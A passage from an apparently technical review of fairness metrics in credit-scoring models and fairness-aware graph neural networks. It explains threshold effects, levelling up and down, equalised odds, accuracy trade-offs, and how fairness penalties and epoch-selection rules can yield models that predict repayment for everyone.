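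Brzezinski and colleagues then trained six kinds of classifier on samples of about 1,100 people from the UCI Adult census data. The positive class is an income above $50,000, and the groups are women and men. They varied the share of positive cases from 1% to 99%, kept the groups equal in size, and repeated each evaluation 50 times. Statistical parity was again among the most stable measures. Equal opportunity became unstable at low shares of positive cases, and the FPR gap became unstable at high shares. This pattern is consistent with sampling error, since a test set of a third of the sample contains only about four positive cases when their share is 1%.

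Brzezinski and colleagues acknowledge that their exhaustive count is limited because it treats all confusion matrices as equally likely, including those of models that are wrong about nearly everyone. A dataset of only 56 people also exaggerates how often a measure is undefined or perfect, and their experiment with real data used only one dataset. The stability of statistical parity does not justify relying on it in credit scoring. It is stable because it uses everyone in the group, regardless of outcome, which is also why it contains no information about errors.

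Measuring disparity as a ratio creates a different problem, because the ratio is undefined when a model flags nobody. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used a million synthetic bank records, of which 1.1% were fraudulent and about 4% belonged to the older group. It divided the share of older customers flagged as fraudsters by the share of younger ones, and counted values from 0.8 to 1.2 as acceptable. A support vector machine with 99% accuracy flagged nobody, so its ratio was zero divided by zero. Logistic regression caught almost no fraud and had a ratio of 53.4, but on a training sample with the same proportions it flagged nobody and the ratio was undefined. An undefined ratio is at least a sign that something is wrong. If the paper had subtracted the two shares, as graph papers do, a model that flagged nobody would have had a perfect score of zero.

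### Gaps that depend on the threshold

All the gaps so far compare predicted classes, so they depend on the threshold. Suppose a model gives older clients repayment scores around 0.9 and younger clients scores around 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5, it predicts repayment for everyone and every gap is zero. At 0.7, it predicts repayment only for the older clients, and ΔSP is 100 points. In highly imbalanced credit data, most scores tend to lie on the same side of the threshold, and threshold-based metrics often understate the disparity between groups. Metrics that use the whole range of scores vary less as the imbalance changes.

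*A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) raises two objections to threshold-based fairness metrics in lending. A lender's threshold may depend on how much risk it accepts, market conditions or a regulator's demands, so the same model could look fair at one bank and unfair at another. These metrics also ignore how wrong a score was, so a defaulter with a repayment score of 0.51 counts the same as one with 0.95. In *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026), raising the threshold brought the gap in false positive rates close to zero while the gap in false negative rates approached 100 percentage points.

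Giang and colleagues also compared models using an alternative measure, ABROCA. A ROC curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. ABROCA is the area between the two groups' curves, so it is zero if the model ranks borrowers equally well in both groups. On the Credit scoring data, the LFR neural network that labelled everyone a good risk had an ABROCA of 0.064, the worst of the 14 models for which the researchers could calculate it. An ordinary neural network had the best ABROCA of the 14, 0.0005, despite a ΔSP of 3 points.

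A useless model can also have a good ABROCA. If its scores are close to random in both groups, the two ROC curves nearly coincide, so the area between them is close to zero. The LFR model that rejected every applicant in the Credit approval data had the best ABROCA in that comparison, 0.004.

### Calibration, precision and error rates

Lenders also care whether a score means the same thing in each group. A score is calibrated within groups if, among the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7, 70% turn out to be positive. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) combined calibration with two balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups among positive cases and among negative cases. They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if perfect prediction is possible or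 the groups have equal base rates. They also proved that if a score comes close to meeting all three, the data must come close to one of those two cases.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for predicted classes. In place of calibration she used predictive parity, which requires equal precision in the two groups. Precision, the false positive rate and the base rate $p$ are linked by

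$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

If two groups have different base rates but the same precision, they cannot also have the same TPR and FPR, unless the model makes no false positives. Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending (the positive class). ProPublica had found a higher false positive rate among black defendants, and the tool's developer replied that its precision was similar for black and white defendants. Chouldechova showed that the higher false positive rate follows from the similar precision, because 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants.

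In the two-group lending example, precision is 90% in group A and 67.5% in group B. Raising group B's precision to 90% while keeping its TPR at 90% would lower its false positive rate from 65% to 15%, compared with 40% in group A. The model would then approve 60% of group B and 80% of group A. The group that repays less often therefore has a higher false positive rate than the other group when approval rates are equal, but a lower one when precision is equal.

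If a model approves everyone, its precision and accuracy in each group both equal that group's base rate, so the gap in either measure is the difference in base rates and is not automatically zero. The two LFR models that labelled everyone a good risk had precision gaps of 3.7 points on the German data and 3.1 points on the Credit scoring data. These gaps would not have looked suspicious, since an ordinary decision tree had a gap of 2.9 points on the German data.

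## How a fairness requirement can raise false positives

To close a gap between two groups, a lender usually has to change how many people its model predicts positive in at least one group, which changes the false positive rate. This happens with any classifier, with or without a graph. The effect is easiest to follow when default is the positive class. Positives are then rare, and a false positive is a person flagged as a defaulter who would have repaid.

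### Flagging more people when defaults are rare

In a group with base rate $p$, the share of people flagged is $p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p) \cdot \text{FPR}$. Suppose group A has 10,000 people, of whom 200 will default. The model flags 500 people, including 120 of the defaulters. Its TPR is 120/200, or 60%, and its FPR is 380/9,800, or about 3.9%. With a base rate of 2%, the formula gives 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.039, or about 5%, which matches the 500 people flagged.

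The model flags 8% of group B. To reach statistical parity, the lender lowers the threshold for group A until the model flags 300 more people. The model had already flagged those with the highest default scores, so defaulters are scarcer among the next 300. Suppose 20 of them are defaulters. The model now flags 140 defaulters and 660 repayers in group A, so the group's FPR rises from 3.9% to 6.7% and precision falls from 24% to 17.5%.

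Even a perfect ranking of borrowers would not have prevented the rise. Solving the identity for the false positive rate gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{share flagged} - p \cdot \text{TPR}}{1-p},$$

and the TPR cannot exceed 100%. If a model flags 8% of a group in which 2% default, its FPR is at least 6/98, or 6.1%, even if it catches every defaulter. When defaults are rare, few defaulters are left to find, so most of the extra flags fall on people who would have repaid.

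### Levelling up and levelling down

The lender could also reach parity by flagging fewer people in group B. Suppose 400 of the group's 10,000 people will default, and the model flags 800 people, including 240 of the defaulters. If the lender raises the threshold until the model flags only 500, the lender clears 300 people, perhaps 50 of whom will default.

| | A at 5% | A raised to 8% | B at 8% | B lowered to 5% |
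|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged | 120 | 140 | 240 | 190 |
| Repayers flagged | 380 | 660 | 560 | 310 |
| Defaulters missed | 80 | 60 | 160 | 210 |
| TPR | 60% | 70% | 60% | 47.5% |
| FPR | 3.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3.2% |
| Precision | 24% | 17.5% | 30% | 38% |

Flagging more of group A is called levelling down because the lender closes the gap by treating the better-treated group worse, refusing credit to 280 more people who would have repaid. Flagging fewer of group B is called levelling up because the worse-treated group gets more loans. This helps 250 more people who would repay, but it also gives 50 more people debts they cannot repay. Both changes satisfy statistical parity, as does flagging 6.5% of both groups, so the lender needs another criterion to choose among them.

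When repayment is the positive class, false positives are defaulters whom the model predicts will repay. Levelling up raises the FPR in group B from 40% to 52.5%, while levelling down lowers it in group A from 40% to 30%. Whether the lender levels up or down, the false positive rate rises under one of the two choices of positive class.

### The lender's loss ratio

A lender will tend to choose the cheaper direction, which depends on how many good loans it needs to make up for one default. If this loss ratio is $r$, approving someone with default probability $d$ is profitable only if $1-d$ is greater than $rd$, so the lender should flag anyone for whom

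$$d > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

With a loss ratio of 9, a default loses as much as nine good loans earn, so the lender flags people whose default probability is above 10%. Flagging 300 more people in group A (levelling down) loses the profit on 280 good loans but avoids 20 defaults, for a net cost equal to the profit on 100 good loans. Flagging 300 fewer in group B (levelling up) gains 250 good loans but adds 50 defaults, for a net cost of 200, so levelling down is cheaper. With a loss ratio of 6, the costs would be 160 and 50, so levelling up would be cheaper. The two options cost the same at a ratio of about 7.6.

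Actual ratios vary by product. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) write that a lender with a typical portfolio of prime credit cards may need as many as six profitable accounts to offset one it writes off. For subprime cards, the number is closer to three. These ratios correspond to thresholds of about 14% and 25%.

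### Equalised odds from two ROC curves

Adjusting thresholds can achieve statistical parity but often cannot achieve equalised odds, which requires both the true positive rate and the FPR to match across groups. Hardt and colleagues showed how to achieve equalised odds by post-processing, which changes how the lender turns scores into decisions without changing the trained model. The lender needs each applicant's score and group, along with past data on how scores relate to outcomes in each group. Hardt and colleagues code repayment as positive, so in their work the FPR is the share of defaulters approved.

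Each group has its own ROC curve, which runs from 0% TPR and FPR, where the lender approves nobody, to 100% for both, where it approves everybody. If the score separates repayers from defaulters better in one group, that group's curve tends to be higher, with a larger TPR at the same FPR. Equalised odds requires both groups to have the same TPR and the same FPR. If one curve is above the other everywhere between its ends, no pair of thresholds meets this requirement unless the lender approves nobody or everybody.

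Hardt and colleagues match approval rates across groups, for both repayers and defaulters, by making some decisions at random. Suppose a lender's usual thresholds approve 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in a well-predicted group, and 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in a poorly predicted one. In the well-predicted group, a stricter threshold would approve 50% of repayers and 5% of defaulters, and a more lenient one 90% and 55%. The lender approves everyone in that group above the strict threshold, refuses everyone below the lenient one, and flips a coin for anyone in between. The lender then approves 70% of its repayers and 30% of its defaulters, which is halfway between the two thresholds' rates and the same as in the poorly predicted group.

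| Rule | Well-predicted group: TPR / FPR | Poorly predicted group: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Usual thresholds | 80% / 20% | 70% / 30% |
| Equalised odds | 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% |
| Equal opportunity, levelling up | 80% / 20% | 80% / 45% |
| Equal opportunity, levelling down | 70% / 15% | 70% / 30% |

In this example, equalised odds worsens both rates for the well-predicted group without helping the other group. A coin flip decides the outcome for 40% of the well-predicted group's repayers. The lender could pick a different common point, but random decisions cannot bring a group above its own curve. The best available points therefore lie on whichever curve is lower, so the classifier, as Hardt and colleagues write, "must classify everyone as poorly as the hardest group".

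Equal opportunity requires only the TPRs to match, so one fixed threshold per group is enough. The lender can keep its more accurate decisions for the well-predicted group. But if it raises the poorly predicted group's TPR to match, that group's FPR also rises, in this example from 30% to 45%.

Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the score is the best possible, the best classifier derived in this way has the lowest expected loss of any classifier that satisfies equalised odds. If the score is close to the best possible, so is the derived classifier. The comparison is only with other classifiers that satisfy equalised odds, so the derived classifier's expected loss can still be much higher than that of an unconstrained model.

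### What the criteria cost on American credit scores

To estimate that loss, Hardt and colleagues used a sample of 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003 and compared four racial groups. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. The hypothetical lender breaks even when 18% of borrowers default, so a default loses 82/18, or about 4.6, times as much as a repaid loan earns.

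| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Statistical parity | 69.8% |

The scores predicted default most accurately for white borrowers. The lender could still use that extra accuracy under equal opportunity, but not under equalised odds. Equalised odds also led to more cautious lending, which made it slightly harder for borrowers in every group who would have repaid to get a loan. The size of the poorly predicted group makes little difference, because equalised odds limits every group to the error rates achievable for that group, even if it is small.

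The ranking of the criteria is more informative than the exact percentages. At the score where 18% of people default on some account, only about 2% default on a new loan. Hardt and colleagues used default on any account partly because a higher default rate shows the difference between equal opportunity and equalised odds more clearly. A lender that counted only defaults on its own loans would have a different loss ratio and different costs.

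### The Philadelphia Fed's fairness goals

Meursault and colleagues studied a more recent case, in which the lender deliberately levels up. Using a panel of American credit files from 2000 to 2021, they compared people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods, where the median income is below 80% of the surrounding metropolitan area's, with people elsewhere. They excluded anyone already in default and predicted whether each remaining person would fall at least 90 days behind on any account within two years. They treated repayment as the positive class.

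The researchers trained a logistic regression and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and tested both on data from later years. They measured profit as true positives minus four times false positives, a loss ratio of 4. With one threshold for everyone, the XGBoost model approved 91% of repayers in higher-income neighbourhoods but only 85% in lower-income ones. Its inputs included no information about where people lived, but its scores were less accurate in the lower-income neighbourhoods.

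To equalise the two rates, Meursault and colleagues lowered the threshold for lower-income neighbourhoods and left the other unchanged. Hardt and colleagues' method would also have raised the other threshold slightly, for a little more profit, but Meursault and colleagues did not want to reduce any group's access to credit. They also tested weaker fairness goals that moved the threshold one third or two thirds of the way. It is unclear whether American fair-lending law allows thresholds that depend on neighbourhood.

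| Share of people in lower-income neighbourhoods | One threshold | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Approved and repaid (true positives) | 58.6% | 68.2% |
| Approved and defaulted (false positives) | 2.3% | 4.1% |

These figures are shares of the whole group, not error rates, but the number of defaulters in the group doesn't change, so the false positive rate rises in proportion to the false positives, by about 78%. The Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning*, a summary of the research for a general audience, warns that these borrowers may face aggressive debt collection and court action, and that a lower credit score will make it harder for them to borrow again.

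Meursault and colleagues estimate that equalising the rates costs the lender about 0.6% of its profit, but the shares in the table imply that profit would rise. For every 100 people in lower-income neighbourhoods, the lender gains 9.6 good loans and 1.8 defaults. At a loss ratio of 4, that would add the profit from 2.4 good loans. At least one of the figures must be wrong or calculated on a different basis. A lower threshold can only add approvals, so good loans and defaults both rise, but the number of extra defaults for each extra good loan is uncertain.

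Switching to a better model can offset the profit lost to a fairness requirement. If the profit from XGBoost with one threshold is set at 1,000, logistic regression with one threshold earned just under 990, and XGBoost with equal true positive rates (TPRs) earned just under 995. A lender that moved from logistic regression to XGBoost and equalized TPRs would therefore increase its profit and close the TPR gap. A lender already using XGBoost would give up some profit to close the gap.

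### Whether fairness has to cost accuracy

Researchers disagree about whether such costs are unavoidable. The argument that they are starts from optimisation. A fairness requirement rules out some classifiers, so the best one that remains cannot be more accurate than the best one overall. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked how large the loss must be. They studied statistical parity and equal opportunity, and gave the derivation in an earlier preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017). If the best fair classifier makes no random decisions, the extra cost is

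$$\text{cost} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\eta(x) - c| \cdot \text{changed}(x)\,\big].$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that a person with features $x$ is positive, and $c$ is the best threshold without a fairness requirement. The last term is 1 if the requirement changes the decision about that person and 0 otherwise. Changing a decision near the threshold is only slightly worse for the lender, who was almost indifferent about it.

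In the example of groups A and B, the loss ratio is 9, so the threshold is a default probability of 10%. The 300 extra people flagged in group A default at an average rate of 6.7%, which is 3.3 points below the threshold. The 300 people cleared in group B default at a rate of 16.7%, which is 6.7 points above it. By the formula, levelling up is therefore twice as expensive, which matches the result from the count of good loans.

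Menon and Williamson found that a lender loses no predictive performance by requiring a level of fairness that its best unconstrained classifier already meets. That level tends to be higher when a person's group is hard to predict from the features, or when the people likely to be positive are not concentrated in one group. Beyond that level, each further step towards fairness reduces performance by at least as much as the one before.

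They assume that the labels used to measure accuracy are correct. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, questioned this assumption. Labels can contain the bias that a fairness requirement is meant to remove, for example if they record whom a prejudiced manager hired. A fairer model then looks less accurate because it disagrees with the biased labels, even if it is closer to the truth.

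Real data rarely include unbiased labels to compare against, so Wick and colleagues simulated label bias. In one experiment, they took the COMPAS data on reoffending, treated the recorded outcomes as true, and selected people so that both groups had the same base rate. They then added bias to the labels and trained ordinary and fairness-aware classifiers on them. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the biased labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones. Their advantage on the original labels grew as the researchers added more bias.

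The result depends on the groups having equal base rates. When Wick and colleagues kept the real difference between the groups, the fairness requirement reduced accuracy at low levels of added bias, even measured against the original labels, and improved it only once the added bias was large enough. They consider the earlier theory sound and say that the right conclusion depends on which assumptions fit the data. NeurIPS 2019 accepted the paper for its ideas, although reviewers found the experimental validation lacking. One reviewer objected that the researchers' method, which applies the fairness requirement to people without labels, assumes that this unlabelled data is fair.

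Credit data only partly fit these assumptions. A missed payment is a recorded event rather than a manager's opinion, so prejudice is less likely to distort the label directly. Base rates also often differ between groups. But a lender knows the outcomes only of people it approved, which can also distort the data. Wick and colleagues tested one form of this selection bias by leaving some of one group's positive cases out of the training data. Two fairness-aware methods that relied on the distorted sample overcorrected, becoming less accurate and unfair to the other group.

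In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) studied four real programmes. They used models to choose people for mental health outreach in Kansas, apartment buildings for safety inspections in California, students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador, and American classroom projects that might not get funding. The positive class was the cases that needed help. Before any adjustment, the disparities in TPR ranged from 50% to 250%. Rodolfa and colleagues set separate thresholds to equalise the TPRs and tested them on later data. Precision changed by no more than one percentage point in any of the four cases, which is at most five people on the outreach list of 500.

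Each programme could help only a fixed number of cases. Equalising the rates therefore moved places on the list from the better-served group to another, and the total number of false positives held steady as long as precision did. The lists were also short compared with the populations. The one in El Salvador had 10,000 of about 300,000 students. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that cases just below such a high threshold are nearly as likely to need help as those just above it, so exchanging them lowers precision very little. Changes near the threshold have little effect on accuracy in Menon and Williamson's formula for the same reason.

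Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger trade-offs when a programme has fewer limits on its resources and when the features predict much less well for one group. Lending meets both conditions. A lender can approve as many applicants as it finds profitable, and the lender in the Philadelphia study approved about 61% of people in lower-income neighbourhoods even before the threshold changed. The scores in that study were also less accurate in those neighbourhoods. Small losses in the four programmes are therefore weak evidence that a lender's losses would be small.

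Better prediction can either reduce or increase the accuracy lost to a fairness requirement. A perfect model satisfies equalised odds with no loss of accuracy, so features that predict repayment more accurately in every group can reduce the loss under that criterion. Training a better model on the same features can increase it. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2019), in *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning*, proved that as a score gets closer to the best possible one, it violates equalised odds and statistical parity more strongly. This happens because such a score reflects real differences between groups more fully. A lender that replaces a crude model with a better one may therefore find a wider gap between its groups and have to change more decisions to close it.

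## Why fair graph models drift towards one answer for everyone

The lenders in the previous examples trained a model first and then moved its thresholds. Most fairness-aware GNNs instead build the fairness requirement into training, so it changes the scores. Training can then close the gap between two groups by giving everyone a similar score. Repayment is the positive class from here on, so if most people in the data repay, these scores all lie above 0.5 and the model predicts repayment for everyone.

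### How fairness enters training

The most direct method adds the gap between groups to the loss that training minimises. Tavassoli Kejani, Dornaika and Loubes (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Fairness Regularization for GNNs with Incomplete Sensitive Information*, use the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{EO} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{SP}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{SP} = \left|\frac{1}{|D_1|}\sum_{i \in D_1} p_i - \frac{1}{|D_0|}\sum_{j \in D_0} p_j\right|.$$

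$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the average cross-entropy, $D_1$ and $D_0$ are the labelled people in each group, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability that person $i$ is positive. $\mathcal{L}_{EO}$ is the same difference calculated only for people who are truly positive. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each penalty, and the researchers tried values from 0.01 to 5. The penalties use probabilities instead of predicted classes because training follows the slope of the loss, and a predicted class is always 0 or 1, so it has no useful slope.

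FairGNN, introduced in *Say No to the Discrimination* (Dai and Wang, 2020), also works on the network's internal representations. It combines a GNN classifier with an adversary, a second network that learns to predict each person's group from the classifier's representations. The classifier learns to predict the label while making the adversary fail. Few people disclose sensitive attributes, so a third network estimates the missing ones. In their two largest graphs, Dai and Wang assumed that only 200 of about 67,000 users had disclosed theirs. A penalty on the predictions makes training more stable.

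NIFTY, the method that Agarwal and colleagues introduced along with the Credit and German graphs, compares each node with altered copies. One copy has the sensitive attribute flipped, and another has random noise in its other features and some of its edges removed. The loss is $(1-\lambda)$ times the cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the distance between the original and altered representations, with $\lambda = 0.6$ in the main experiments. NIFTY also rescales the network's weights to limit how much a small change in the features can alter a representation.

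Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, objected that methods which filter out group information also discard useful information. FairSIN adds information instead. Before message passing, it replaces a node's features $x$ with

$$\tilde{x} = x + \delta \cdot \text{MLP}(x),$$

where the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network that does not use the graph) estimates the average features of the node's neighbours in the other group. Adding them should cancel the traces of the node's own group. FairSIN needs an estimate because many nodes have few such neighbours. In the Credit graph, Ye and colleagues count an average of 3.8 among a client's 96 neighbours. The full version of FairSIN repeats the step in every layer and also trains an adversary like FairGNN's.

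If every client had the same representation, the parity penalty would be zero, an adversary could only guess, and NIFTY's altered copies would match their originals. Only the cross-entropy term penalizes this outcome.

### What a model predicts when it cannot tell people apart

Suppose training has removed everything that distinguishes repayers from defaulters. The model then has to give every client the same probability $q$. If a share $p$ of clients repay, the average cross-entropy is

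$$-p \ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q), \qquad \text{with slope} \qquad \frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The slope is zero at $q = p$, so the best single prediction is the base rate. On the Credit graph the base rate is 0.78, and predicting it for everyone gives a loss of 0.53, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 0.5. Since 0.78 is above the threshold, the model predicts repayment for everyone, so ΔSP and ΔEO are both zero and the false positive rate is 100%.

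A model can reach the same result even when it has plenty of information. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of older and younger clients and knows only whether each has ever paid late. Of the older clients, 85% have a clean record, compared with 65% of the younger ones. In both groups, 90% of clients with a clean record repay and 42% of the others do, so 78% repay overall. The model sets only two scores, one for clients with a clean record and one for the others, and the parity penalty is 0.2 times the difference between them. Minimising the cross-entropy plus $\beta$ times this penalty gives the following results.

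| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Score, clean record | Score, late payer | Accuracy | ΔSP | FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 82% | 20 points | 34% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 78% | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 78% | 0 | 100% | 50% |

The late payers' score passes 0.5 at a weight of 0.4, and above that weight the model predicts repayment for everyone. The two scores become equal only at a weight of about 2.6. At a weight of 0.5, the penalty is still about three-quarters of its original size because the two groups' average scores still differ. The reported ΔSP is already zero because it depends only on which side of the threshold each score is on.

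With balanced classes, this early jump does not happen. Suppose 60% of older and 40% of younger clients have a clean record, and 74% of clients with a clean record and 26% of the others repay, so that half of all clients repay. As the weight rises, the two scores approach 0.5 from opposite sides and meet there when the weight reaches 2.4. The model therefore keeps its original predictions as long as it can rank clients.

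Removing group information from real data also removes some information about repayment, though apparently not much. When Agarwal and colleagues added NIFTY to five kinds of GNN, the AUC on the Credit graph fell in all five, by 1.0 to 2.4 points. Yang and colleagues found that an adversary without their added features often made predictions less accurate. Ye and colleagues tested a stripped-down model that, like NIFTY, learned to give similar representations to altered copies of the graph. On the Credit graph, its fairness gaps were fairly small, but its false positive rate rose sharply.

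Parity does not require the model to give up this information. Group counts in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* (Qian, Mao and colleagues, 2024) imply that 78.4% of one age group in the Credit graph repays and 72.8% of the other, so a perfect model would have a ΔSP of 5.6 points. A model could close a gap of that size by changing its predictions for a small share of clients. When Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues added their penalties to a graph convolutional network (GCN), ΔSP on the Credit graph fell from 9.6 to 1.5 points while balanced accuracy stayed at 64%. Training with a fairness penalty therefore does not always produce a constant answer, although a constant answer would satisfy the penalty.

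### What a constant answer costs

On the Credit graph, giving everyone the same answer beats an ordinary GCN on both accuracy and F1, so a researcher who judges models by those measures will not notice a loss. The Pokec graphs, which come from a Slovak social network and have friendships as edges, provide a contrast because their two classes are almost equally common, with 51% of users positive in Pokec-n and 54% in Pokec-z. The task is to predict a user's field of work, and the sensitive attribute is the user's region. The GCN figures below are from Ye and colleagues, and the others are calculated from the share of positives.

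| Graph | Accuracy, GCN | Accuracy, everyone positive | F1, GCN | F1, everyone positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 75.7% | 77.9% | 84.0% | 87.6% |
| Pokec-n | 69.7% | 51% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Pokec-z | 69.6% | 54% | 70.0% | 70.1% |

On the Pokec graphs, giving everyone the same answer lowers accuracy by 16 to 19 points, which any researcher would notice. F1 barely changes, so a researcher relying on it can miss a model that gives everyone a positive answer, even when the data is balanced.

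Training minimises cross-entropy rather than maximising accuracy, and even on the Credit graph, a model that ranks clients reasonably well can achieve a lower cross-entropy than a constant one. Imbalance causes harm mainly in two other ways. It puts the base rate far above the threshold, so a modest narrowing of the scores is enough to make every prediction positive. It also gives the resulting model high accuracy, so anyone choosing between models by accuracy may select it.

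### How message passing can weaken the signal

If most of a defaulter's neighbours repay, message passing makes the defaulter's representation more like a repayer's. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* describes message passing in general as making the under-representation of rare classes worse, and *GraphSB* (2026) calls the effect minority-class assimilation. It gives a bound on the distance $\Delta$ between the average representations of the two classes after $\ell$ layers:

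$$\|\Delta^{(\ell)}\| \le C\,\big(\sigma_{\max}(W)\,\lambda_2(M)\big)^{\ell}\,\|\Delta^{(0)}\|.$$

The factor $\sigma_{\max}(W)$ is the most that the layer's weights can stretch a representation. The factor $\lambda_2(M)$, an eigenvalue of the averaging matrix, is larger when differences between parts of the graph take longer to even out. If their product is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially with depth. *GraphSB* gives the product as 0.313, so two layers would leave about a tenth of the original distance, ignoring the constant $C$.

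The bound is weaker evidence than it looks. Training can increase the weights until the product is no longer below 1. Averaging also reduces the variation within each class, so two classes can move closer together without becoming harder to separate.

The links in the Credit graph give some reason for concern, because defaulters and repayers have rather similar neighbourhoods. Based on the edge shares that Qian and colleagues report, about 71% of defaulters' links lead to repayers, compared with 84% of repayers' links. If a feature depended only on whether a client repays, the difference between the classes' neighbourhood averages would be about 13% of the difference between the classes themselves. Averaging probably removes less of the difference in practice, because this graph links clients with similar features.

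Qian and colleagues also compared a GCN with an MLP that ignored the edges. On the Credit graph, the MLP had an AUC of 71.4% and the GCN 67.6%. The researchers then deleted some of the links between repayers and defaulters in the same age group. They report removing 30,000, but their edge totals differ by 300,000. The GCN's AUC rose to 91.5%, and its accuracy and F1 imply that its false positive rate fell from about 56% to about 9%.

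That improvement overstates the harm done by message passing. Qian and colleagues used the true outcomes to decide which links to delete, so the remaining links contain information about who defaulted. A lender could not do this for clients whose outcomes are still unknown. The ordinary GCN in Ye and colleagues' comparison used all the original links, and its false positive rate was 46%, far from 100%. Mixed neighbourhoods seem to make defaulters harder to recognise, but they do not by themselves make a model give everyone the same answer.

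### How researchers choose which model to keep

A network's weights change with every pass through the training data, called an epoch, and researchers usually keep the weights from just one epoch. They choose that epoch using validation data, which they keep separate from the training and test data. Qian and colleagues found that papers on fair GNNs used different rules for this choice, and that NIFTY's experiments used one rule for NIFTY and another for FairGNN. The table also includes the rule Qian and colleagues propose and the one from Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues. The last column covers a model that ranks clients well but scores them all above 0.5.

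| Rule for choosing the epoch | Where it was used | Could it choose this model on the Credit graph? |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fairness gaps, with minimum accuracy and AUC | FairGNN's code | Yes |
| Lowest validation loss | NIFTY | Only if its loss is the lowest |
| Highest validation AUC | FairGNN in NIFTY's experiments | Only if its AUC is the highest |
| Smallest fairness gaps, with minimum accuracy, AUC and F1 | Proposed by Qian and colleagues | Yes |
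| Balanced accuracy plus a fairness score | Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues | Only if every other epoch is poor |

The choice of rule greatly affects the reported results. When Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on the German graph, ΔSP was 2.6 points under the FairGNN rule, 8.2 under the lowest-loss rule and 5.6 under the highest-AUC rule.

Their own rule keeps the epoch with the smallest sum of ΔSP and ΔEO among those whose accuracy, AUC and F1 each reach a set fraction of the best value from any epoch. The algorithm tries fractions from 95% down to 90% without stopping early, so in practice the minimum is 90%. On the Credit graph, a model that predicts repayment for everyone has an accuracy of 77.9%. It would pass the accuracy test unless some other epoch exceeded 86.5%, which is well above anything reported for the original graph. It would pass the F1 test even more easily. Its ΔSP and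 ΔEO are both zero, so no other epoch can have a smaller sum.

The AUC requirement is the only real obstacle to this drift. If the best epoch has an AUC of 72%, the minimum is about 65%. That rules out a model that gives everyone an identical score, since its AUC is 50%, but it still allows a model with an AUC of 71% that scores everyone above 0.5 and so gives them all the same answer.

Qian and colleagues' results for the MLP, which had no fairness penalty, suggest that their rule chose such models. Over five runs on the Credit graph, the MLP's ΔSP averaged 2.26 points with a standard deviation of 4.51, and its ΔEO averaged 1.78 with a standard deviation of 3.56. The standard deviation of five non-negative numbers can be at most twice their mean, and it reaches that limit only when four of them are zero. Both results are at the limit, to within rounding, so four of the five runs apparently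 had no gaps.

Accuracy and F1 fit the same explanation. If four runs had the constant classifier's accuracy of 77.88% and F1 of 87.56%, the fifth must have had 73.03% and 81.36% to produce the reported averages. The standard deviations would then be 1.94 and 2.48, as reported. The MLP's AUC averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of only 0.5, so every run still ranked clients fairly well.

Qian and colleagues concluded that a simple MLP was more accurate and fairer than the GNNs on this graph. Its higher AUC supports part of that conclusion, but its accuracy, F1 and small fairness gaps seem to come mostly from predicting that everyone would repay. A model can therefore give everyone the same answer even when nothing in its training rewards fairness. This probably happened because early in training the network had learned the base rate and a rough ranking, but its scores were still close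 together. Choosing the epoch with the smallest gaps would select that stage of training.

Requiring a minimum accuracy works better when the classes are balanced. Qian and colleagues ran FairGNN on a graph of about 400 NBA players to predict whether each player earns more than the median salary. The highest-AUC rule selected a model with an AUC of 79.8% that predicted a low salary for every player, so its F1 and false positive rate were zero and it had no fairness gaps. Its accuracy was 47.9%, far too low to pass the rule that Qian and colleagues proposed, which selected a model with an accuracy of 70.9%.

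Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues chose the epoch with the highest value of

$$\text{balanced accuracy} + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - \Delta_{EO}) + (100 - \Delta_{SP})\big].$$

A constant classifier scores 50 + 100 = 150. On the Credit graph's test data, their GCN would score about 155 without the fairness penalties and 163 with them. A constant classifier would outscore a model only if the model's average gap, in percentage points, was larger than its balanced accuracy minus 50.

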